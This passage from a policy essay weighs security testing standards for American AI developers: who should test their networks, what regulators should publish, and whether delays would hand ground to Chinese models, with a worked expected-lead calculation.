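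Developers may also hesitate to show the NSA how to get into their networks, since breaking into networks is part of its job. Foreign customers might worry even more. Research centres or private auditors could do most tests and give the government only the results. The public should see less, because a detailed report on a failed test would help thieves. Once companies had repaired the faults, a regulator could still publish which ones passed, at what level and when. If it published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether the regime was strict or lenient.

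Another objection is that slowing American developers would help Chinese ones. According to the War on the Rocks article, every unpredictable pause in access to American models pushes customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. But a developer with poor security may lose its lead anyway, because China could steal its weights.

Suppose the best American model is six months ahead and, without a standard, there is a 30% chance of a theft that wipes out the lead. The expected lead is then 4.2 months (70% of six). If a standard cuts the risk to 10% but delays the model by a month, the expected lead rises to 4.5 months (90% of five). If it delays the model by two months, the expected lead falls to 3.6 months (90% of four). So the objection has force against a slow or erratic regime, but much less against one that gives developers notice of its requirements so they can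 prepare before the model is ready.
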